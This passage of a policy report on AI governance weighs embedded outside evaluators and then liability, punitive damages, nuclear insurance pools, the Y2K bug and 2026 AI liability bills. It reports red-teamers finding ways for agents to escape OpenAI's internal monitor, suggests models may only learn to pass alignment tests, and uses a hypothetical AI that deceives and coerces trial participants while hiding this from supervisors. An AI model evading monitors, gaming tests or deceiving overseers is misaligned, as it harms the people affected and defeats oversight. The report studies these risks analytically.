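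Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) changed the rules for about half of them. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The state regulator could punish polluters, so honest reports had consequences. AI companies also choose their own assessors, but METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies they assess.

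Legal power does not guarantee action either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not pushed hard enough to get them fixed.

### When outside findings changed what companies did

In the clearest case in AI, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru needed no special access to test commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese firm Megvii made few mistakes with light-skinned men but misclassified between 21% and 35% of dark-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the three companies had cut that error rate by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos,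 which the first study had not covered, misclassified 31% and 22% of dark-skinned women.

Five companies are a small sample, but the difference suggests that naming the first three made them act. It helped that anyone could check the result, that customers cared about accuracy and that better training data would fix much of the problem. Under this report's definition, the improvement is a working mitigation for that one error, although critics of face recognition may not want the software to recognise more people correctly.

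Embedded evaluation is too new for a similar comparison, but METR's earlier reviews did change what Anthropic wrote. METR (2026) found in May that an Anthropic report on the risk of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion on other evidence and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. The review made the document more honest but did not require the company to change anything else it did.

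A review that autumn came shortly before a more important decision. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), in the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic put the figure just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, so METR may or may not have influenced the decision.

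The best evidence so far that an evaluator changed a frontier developer's practice comes from OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and learned that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz reports that it has also provisionally agreed to a second test. The flaw was specific, and OpenAI could fix it without giving up a product. No frontier developer has yet abandoned a model it wanted to build because of an outside finding.

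### What evaluators can and cannot carry

The strongest argument for relying on evaluators is speed. Amodei promised to admit them in mid-September 2026, METR's team was at work by mid-October, and it published its first findings on 5 November. In the same weeks, the Senate's talks on a safety law broke down. Evaluators also have expertise that governments lack, and the European Commission's AI Office pays METR for technical help. Finally, rival companies will show an outsider things they would never show each other. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

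That access depends on goodwill, and METR acknowledges in the same report that needing good relations with the companies affected its process and some of its judgements. Gyges (2026) makes this criticism most harshly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from reviewing Anthropic. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and share a research centre with some of them. Gyges also considers it too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR's openness about its ties makes its reports easier to judge but does not remove the conflict. OpenAI's protocols at least include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts.

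Evaluators that are independent of the companies depend on donors. In a progress report, METR (2025) told supporters that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. That is a large sum for a charity to raise every year, though trivial for a frontier developer. A public levy on developers would be safer, because they could not withhold it after a bad report. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

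Evaluators also face a scientific problem that money would not solve. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "auditing" is premature. Accountants check figures against agreed rules, but nobody has a settled method for finding out whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report good scores on alignment tests, but their training may only have taught the models to pass them. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish the evidence so that many researchers can argue over it. Six weeks after she published this, Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's report.

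The arrangement may also give the impression that somebody has made a decision when nobody has. A minister who hears that independent experts work inside the laboratories may assume they would stop anything dangerous. METR has previously had to explain publicly that it was not an auditor and did not provide meaningful oversight, because people thought it did. Developers could reduce this risk of misunderstanding by stating before an assessment which findings would lead them to delay or withdraw a model, and who would confirm that they had done so. The 2026 agreements specify in some detail what evaluators may see and publish, but the evaluators' announcements include no commitment by either company to a particular action if the findings are bad.

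## Legal liability and who pays

A court can make a company pay for the harm its model causes, which outside evaluators cannot do. Someone has to suffer harm before anyone can sue, but a company that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. The threat of a lawsuit can therefore create a forward-looking responsibility that no regulator has spelled out. It also changes the incentives in the volunteer's dilemma, because a developer saves money by preventing injuries to strangers who could sue.

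### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should usually fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", meaning whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

Courts more often ask whether the defendant was careless, and Judge Learned Hand gave a formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours, so nobody was aboard to raise the alarm. Under Hand's formula, an owner is careless if he skips a precaution whose burden (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Hand held that the barge's owner failed this test by not keeping someone aboard during working hours.

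Suppose 1,000 hospitals use an AI agent to order drugs (all numbers here are invented). Each year there is a 1% chance that a fault in the agent corrupts orders at every hospital and causes a $500 million loss, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. A second check on every order would cut the chance to 0.2% and the expected loss to $1 million. The check is therefore worth $4 million a year, and either the developer or the hospitals could do it.

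| Precaution | Cost per year | Expected loss it prevents | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs a second model that checks every order | $2 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Each hospital pays a pharmacist $50,000 to check | $50 million | $4 million | No |

The developer is the cheapest cost avoider, and it is negligent under Hand's formula if it skips the check. The answer might be different if a hospital used the agent for a drug the developer had told it to exclude, because the hospital could have prevented the harm at no cost.

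The formula requires a probability, and nobody has a reliable one for the largest AI risks. Strict liability avoids part of this problem by making a company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The court doesn't have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and the company has to weigh the risk against the cost of precautions itself. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil illustrates strict liability with a neighbour who keeps a tiger and a builder who blasts with dynamite.

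The difference matters for AI because a victim who alleges carelessness has to name a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, that American courts do not count not building the system as such a step. A developer that followed every standard practice and still lost control of its model might owe nothing, as under the Senate's draft duty of care. Under strict liability it would owe damages, so it would have a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet.

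### When the loss is bigger than the company

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Such a company takes too little care, because it would lose no more in a disaster with damages of ten times its assets than in one with damages equal to its assets.

Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and that a precaution costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The precaution prevents an expected loss of $50 million a year, so the company should take it. But under strict liability, the company's expected saving each year is only 1/2,000 of the damage or of its assets, whichever is smaller.

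| Company's assets | Expected liability the precaution saves | Worth $30 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $5 million | No |
| $60 billion | $30 million | Breaks even |
| $200 billion | $50 million | Yes |

Shavell found that the problem is somewhat milder when companies are liable only if they were careless, because a careful company then escapes liability altogether. In this example, taking the precaution would save a company one-thousandth of its assets on average, so it would do so only if it had more than $30 billion. A company with $10 billion would still skip the precaution.

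Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested whether leading AI companies could pay damages of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Given their finances in mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic might have gone bankrupt unless investors rescued them. Anthropic has since gone public and could probably pay. But the worst cases would cost far more. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and no company could pay for an engineered pandemic on that scale.

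Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expected to find that the industry's main problem was companies being unable to pay for the harm they cause, but he concluded that it was not. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition for market share and founders' optimism distort their decisions at least as much as the inability to pay does. If he is right, even a company that could pay for any accident might take too many risks.

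### Punishing near misses

No court can collect damages after human extinction, and few could after a disaster that bankrupts the defendant. Weil (2024) therefore argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that courts should make companies pay for catastrophes that nearly happened. His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces participants and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm.

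Ordinary damages would come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have done something much worse. Suppose a jury decides that deploying it carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would have the company pay that $2 billion as punitive damages, which comes to $20 million for each participant.

The victims of different accidents would not all get the same share. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, another of Weil's articles, gives the formula:

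S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is one victim's punitive damages, and N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate. CP is the victim's own harm, and CT is all the expected harm that the company could pay for. The last fraction measures how closely the accident is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the victim's expected harm would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they would cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average EP across all the accidents. In the drug trial, each victim suffered a hundredth of the harm and the last fraction is 1, so each gets a hundredth of $2 billion.

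Weil's proposal would require a change in American law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Weil's example is an award of 200 times the ordinary damages. He thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to make the change. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that near misses closely related to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that juries would make erratic guesses about the risk. A company might then benefit more from spending money on good lawyers than on safety research.

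Weil replies that regulators have to estimate the same risks before anything has gone wrong, while a jury at least knows how the system failed. That is a fair answer to the complaint about guessing. The bigger weakness, which Weil acknowledges, is that his scheme works only if companies expect near misses. If the drug trial had just a 1% chance of going visibly wrong, the company would expect to pay 1% of the $2 billion. Restoring the full incentive would take an award of $200 billion, which the company might again be unable to pay.

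Companies could also learn to prevent the embarrassing small failures without reducing the catastrophic risk. The last fraction in the formula is meant to prevent this, but it is the hardest part to estimate. And a company that faces a $2 billion award for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it, which would work against the laws that require developers to report incidents.

### Nuclear power's insurance pool

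In the 1950s, American companies would not build nuclear power stations as long as a single accident could ruin them. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what they could owe. Each operator bought as much private insurance as it could get, which was $60 million at the time, and the government promised up to $500 million more. Victims could claim nothing from the industry above that total.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each operator now buys $500 million of insurance for its site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, for a total of $15.5 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). They would pay in instalments of at most $24.7 million a year per reactor, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for all the money. A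 surcharge can raise the total to just over $16 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

No accident has yet used up the first layer of insurance, according to another Congressional Research Service report. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost insurers about $71 million. The limit was meant as temporary help for a young industry (Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S.*, 2016), but in 2024 Congress extended the act to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*).

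Environmentalists and free-market economists both call the limit a subsidy, because operators do not pay to insure against the worst accidents. Estimates of its size vary widely because they depend on the chance of an accident that has never happened in the United States. The environmental magazine Grist attributes an estimate of $30 million per reactor per year, in 1991 dollars, to the US Energy Information Administration. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office put the subsidy at less than 1% of the cost of electricity from a new reactor, or at most about $6 million a year for a large one.

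It is harder to tell whether the act made reactors safer. The pool gives every owner a reason to worry about the worst-run plant in the country. After Three Mile Island, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose staff inspect plants and compare their performance. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credits it with real improvements. But the owners also feared that another meltdown would turn the public against nuclear power altogether, and federal regulators became much stricter at the same time. The government's own charges for its cover can't have helped much, because, as Trout points out, they were based on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator saved nothing by being careful.

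Japan did not limit nuclear operators' liability. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the official estimate for compensation, decontamination and dismantling the plant grew to ¥21.5 trillion, or about $190 billion. The operator, TEPCO, could not pay, and the government took it over in 2012. In practice, the company's assets limited its liability. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, uses this general point to defend a limit on AI developers' liability. If the law sets the limit well above what a developer could pay and makes the developer insure up to it, victims can collect more than they would from a bankrupt company.

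Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make a very capable AI system safe. He wants developers to bear the risk of the worst accidents so that they keep looking for a solution. The Price-Anderson Act seems to have been better at guaranteeing compensation than at improving safety, which gives some support to his view that a liability limit alone would not make AI safer.

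A pool might still be useful if contributions depended on behaviour. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal for AI companies to jointly cover damages that one of them could not pay, each in proportion to its riskiness. The suggested measures of riskiness include computing power and revenue. Both reflect a company's size more than its carefulness, so the proposal could repeat the mistake in the government's nuclear charges.

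### The year-2000 bug

To save memory, early programmers stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 many computers would treat the year as 1900. Bob Bemer, who had worked at IBM, warned about this in print in 1971 and again in 1979. Few people acted, because the deadline was decades away and programmers assumed somebody would replace their software before then. In 1993 the Canadian consultant Peter de Jager repeated the warning in *Computerworld* under the headline "Doomsday 2000", and companies gradually began to check their systems.

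In 1997, Produce Palace, a grocer in Michigan, filed the first lawsuit over the Y2K bug. It sued the supplier of its cash registers because they crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000. The supplier settled for $250,000. Some forecasters expected such cases to cost as much as $1 trillion worldwide.

American regulators first required companies to disclose their preparations for the Year 2000 computer problem. In August 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission told listed companies to publish how ready they were, what repairs would cost, what could go wrong and what their contingency plans were. That October it brought cases against 37 brokerage firms that had not reported properly. The disclosures let investors, customers and suppliers see which companies were behind in their preparations.

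Two acts of Congress then reduced the legal risks. The first, in October 1998, protected companies that shared information about the bug in good faith, even if the information turned out to be wrong. It also temporarily exempted them from competition law for agreements to correct the problem, but not for fixing prices, boycotting rivals or dividing up customers. The second, in July 1999, made most people who wanted to sue wait up to 90 days while the other side tried to repair the fault. Most defendants would pay only for their own share of the blame, and the act capped punitive damages against small businesses. It did not cover personal injury claims.

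The 1999 act partly shielded companies from liability, and critics worried that it would make them less careful in the last months before the deadline. It probably did little damage, because a company that failed to repair its payroll or billing system would mostly hurt itself. The cheapest cost avoider was the computer's owner, who also paid for the repair, and so had good reasons to act without the threat of a lawsuit. Programmers also knew how to fix the fault and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward, and nobody could postpone the date.

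The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on the Y2K problem. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K Scare* (2005) that much of the money was wasted, because countries, schools and small firms that had done little to prepare also had little trouble. Italy, Russia and South Korea are common examples of such countries.

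This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but weaker evidence that the repairs were unnecessary. Countries that started late relied less on old mainframe computers, could copy repairs made elsewhere, and often ran software that American and European suppliers had already fixed. Some unrepaired systems did fail. A hospital computer in Sheffield, for example, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Banks, utilities and governments probably needed most of their repairs, while many others probably paid for checks they could have skipped. Lawyers and consultants who profited from the fear of lawsuits had little reason to tell these clients that the checks were unnecessary.

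### Did AI companies ask for a liability shield?

In September 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, refused AI laboratories a liability shield, which he said they had requested the week before. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes his version of their request as "we want the government to give us a liability shield", but the record only partly supports Bessent's account.

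Dario Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Wright (2026) in *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers*. The waiver would have covered only competition law and would not have affected a victim's right to sue over a dangerous model. OpenAI's policy chief said his company did not think a waiver was necessary at that point. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had tried to create an exemption.

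By October the request had apparently grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes companies asking Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Such an exemption would take away customers' usual right to sue an illegal cartel for three times their losses. But Congress can exempt joint repairs while keeping price-fixing illegal, as it did in the 1998 act on the year-2000 bug.

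OpenAI did support a true liability shield, though that was in Illinois, several months earlier. State senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444 in February 2026, and Cutinello (2026), in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*, calls it an initiative of OpenAI. The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, covers disasters in which a frontier model causes at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model would have to do this by helping someone make or use a weapon of mass destruction, or by acting on its own in a way that would be a crime for a human. A developer that had published a safety protocol, followed it and issued a report on the model would be liable only if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

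The bill would protect merely careless developers from liability only when the harm is large enough. Such a developer could owe damages if its model injured 99 people, but not if it injured 100. In the earlier example of a $100 billion disaster, a company of any size would expect to save nothing by taking a $30 million precaution, unless its own protocol already required it. Unlike the Price-Anderson Act, which made nuclear operators buy insurance in return for a limit on their liability, SB 3444 doesn't require developers to buy insurance.

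OpenAI said Illinois bill SB3444 would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that people who run very dangerous activities usually have to pay regardless of their state of mind. The bill went back to the Senate's Assignments committee on 22 May without a vote (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Illinois instead passed a law requiring outside safety audits, which both companies had endorsed (Zimmermann, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*, 2026).

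| Proposal in 2026 | What it would limit | Company support |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 3444 | Damages for catastrophes | OpenAI for, Anthropic against |
| Competition-law waiver | Lawsuits over agreements between rivals | Amodei for, OpenAI saw no need in September |
| Senate draft, September | State AI laws on some risks, perhaps including grounds for suing | OpenAI had asked for relief from state laws in 2025 |
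| Anthropic's draft bill, October | Which officials may block a model | Anthropic |

Anthropic's draft would also require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it could stop a release, and would bar other agencies from suspending a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). None of the provisions TechSpot describes would limit what Anthropic owes to victims.

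Bessent was therefore wrong about what Amodei had requested, but right that a leading developer had wanted protection from lawsuits over catastrophes. Making the creators of AI liable for what they build, as he wants, would require more legislation than he suggested. If Congress does nothing, victims will still have to prove carelessness, and a bankrupt developer cannot pay them.

### Making it easier to sue

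Some legislators want to move in the opposite direction. The House Democrat's draft of October 2026, which Law360 reported, had a predecessor in the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. That bill would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over a dangerous design or a missing warning. Illinois's *SB3590* (2026) would do much the same, and would treat a deployer as the developer if the deployer substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it. That rule follows Calabresi's logic, because a company that alters a product is usually best placed to check the alteration.

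The software industry objects that AI is not like other products. Bethany Abbate of the Software and Information Industry Association told the Illinois senators that AI systems keep changing in response to what people type. She also argued that liability for the ideas an AI produces would violate the constitutional right to receive information. That argument has some force when a chatbot expresses an opinion, but much less when an agent deletes a hospital's records.

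The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. People can claim compensation if a defect causes injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, or the loss of property or private data. They do not have to prove that the developer was careless, and developers cannot exclude this liability in their terms of use. If a case is too technical for the victim to prove, a judge can order the company to hand over evidence and can presume that the product was defective.

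The directive leaves gaps that matter for AI. Businesses cannot claim under it, and neither can people who suffer only discrimination or financial loss. In most countries a company can also defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer that loses control of a model in a way no researcher understood might use that defence to avoid liability in the case that AI researchers fear most.

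The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, which would have filled some of the gaps. It would have helped people who sue over carelessness, for example by letting judges presume that a company's breach of its duties had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on the proposal, opposed the decision. Claims that fall outside the new product rules now depend on 27 different national laws.

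### What insurers will cover

An insurer that may have to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. It can charge careless customers more, inspect them, or refuse to cover them. Weil wants the law to require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, so that a company that could not convince an insurer to cover it could not release its system. Insurance can also make people less careful, because somebody else pays. Trout's review of the evidence describes some insurers that enforced safety rules and funded research, and others that cut prices to win customers or encouraged them to hide information.

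Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude them from some policies. Since January 2026, insurers have also been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from ordinary business liability cover. Verisk's insurance arm issued similar exclusions for the year-2000 bug. Insurers can survive one very large claim, but they fear that a fault in a widely used model could cause thousands of claims on the same day.

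An insurance exclusion is a useful warning to a business that was about to give an AI agent control of its accounts. But if the business goes ahead uninsured and cannot pay for the damage, the victims bear the loss. AI developers also have limited insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. A month earlier, Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single lawsuit over pirated books.

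Trout thinks ordinary compulsory insurance would achieve little, because insurers would compete on price and focus on routine claims. He would rather require insurance only for catastrophic risks, which would encourage the few leading developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. Each developer would then have a financial reason to inspect the others. His employer might profit from more demand for AI insurance, though it did not fund the research.

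For disasters that no private insurer would cover, Trout's 2024 paper proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run. The fee would rise with the risk, which officials would estimate by surveying experts and paying them in a way that rewards honest answers. The fees would fund safety research. The scheme would work more like a tax on risk than like insurance because, as Trout admits, a government could not compensate anyone for human extinction either.
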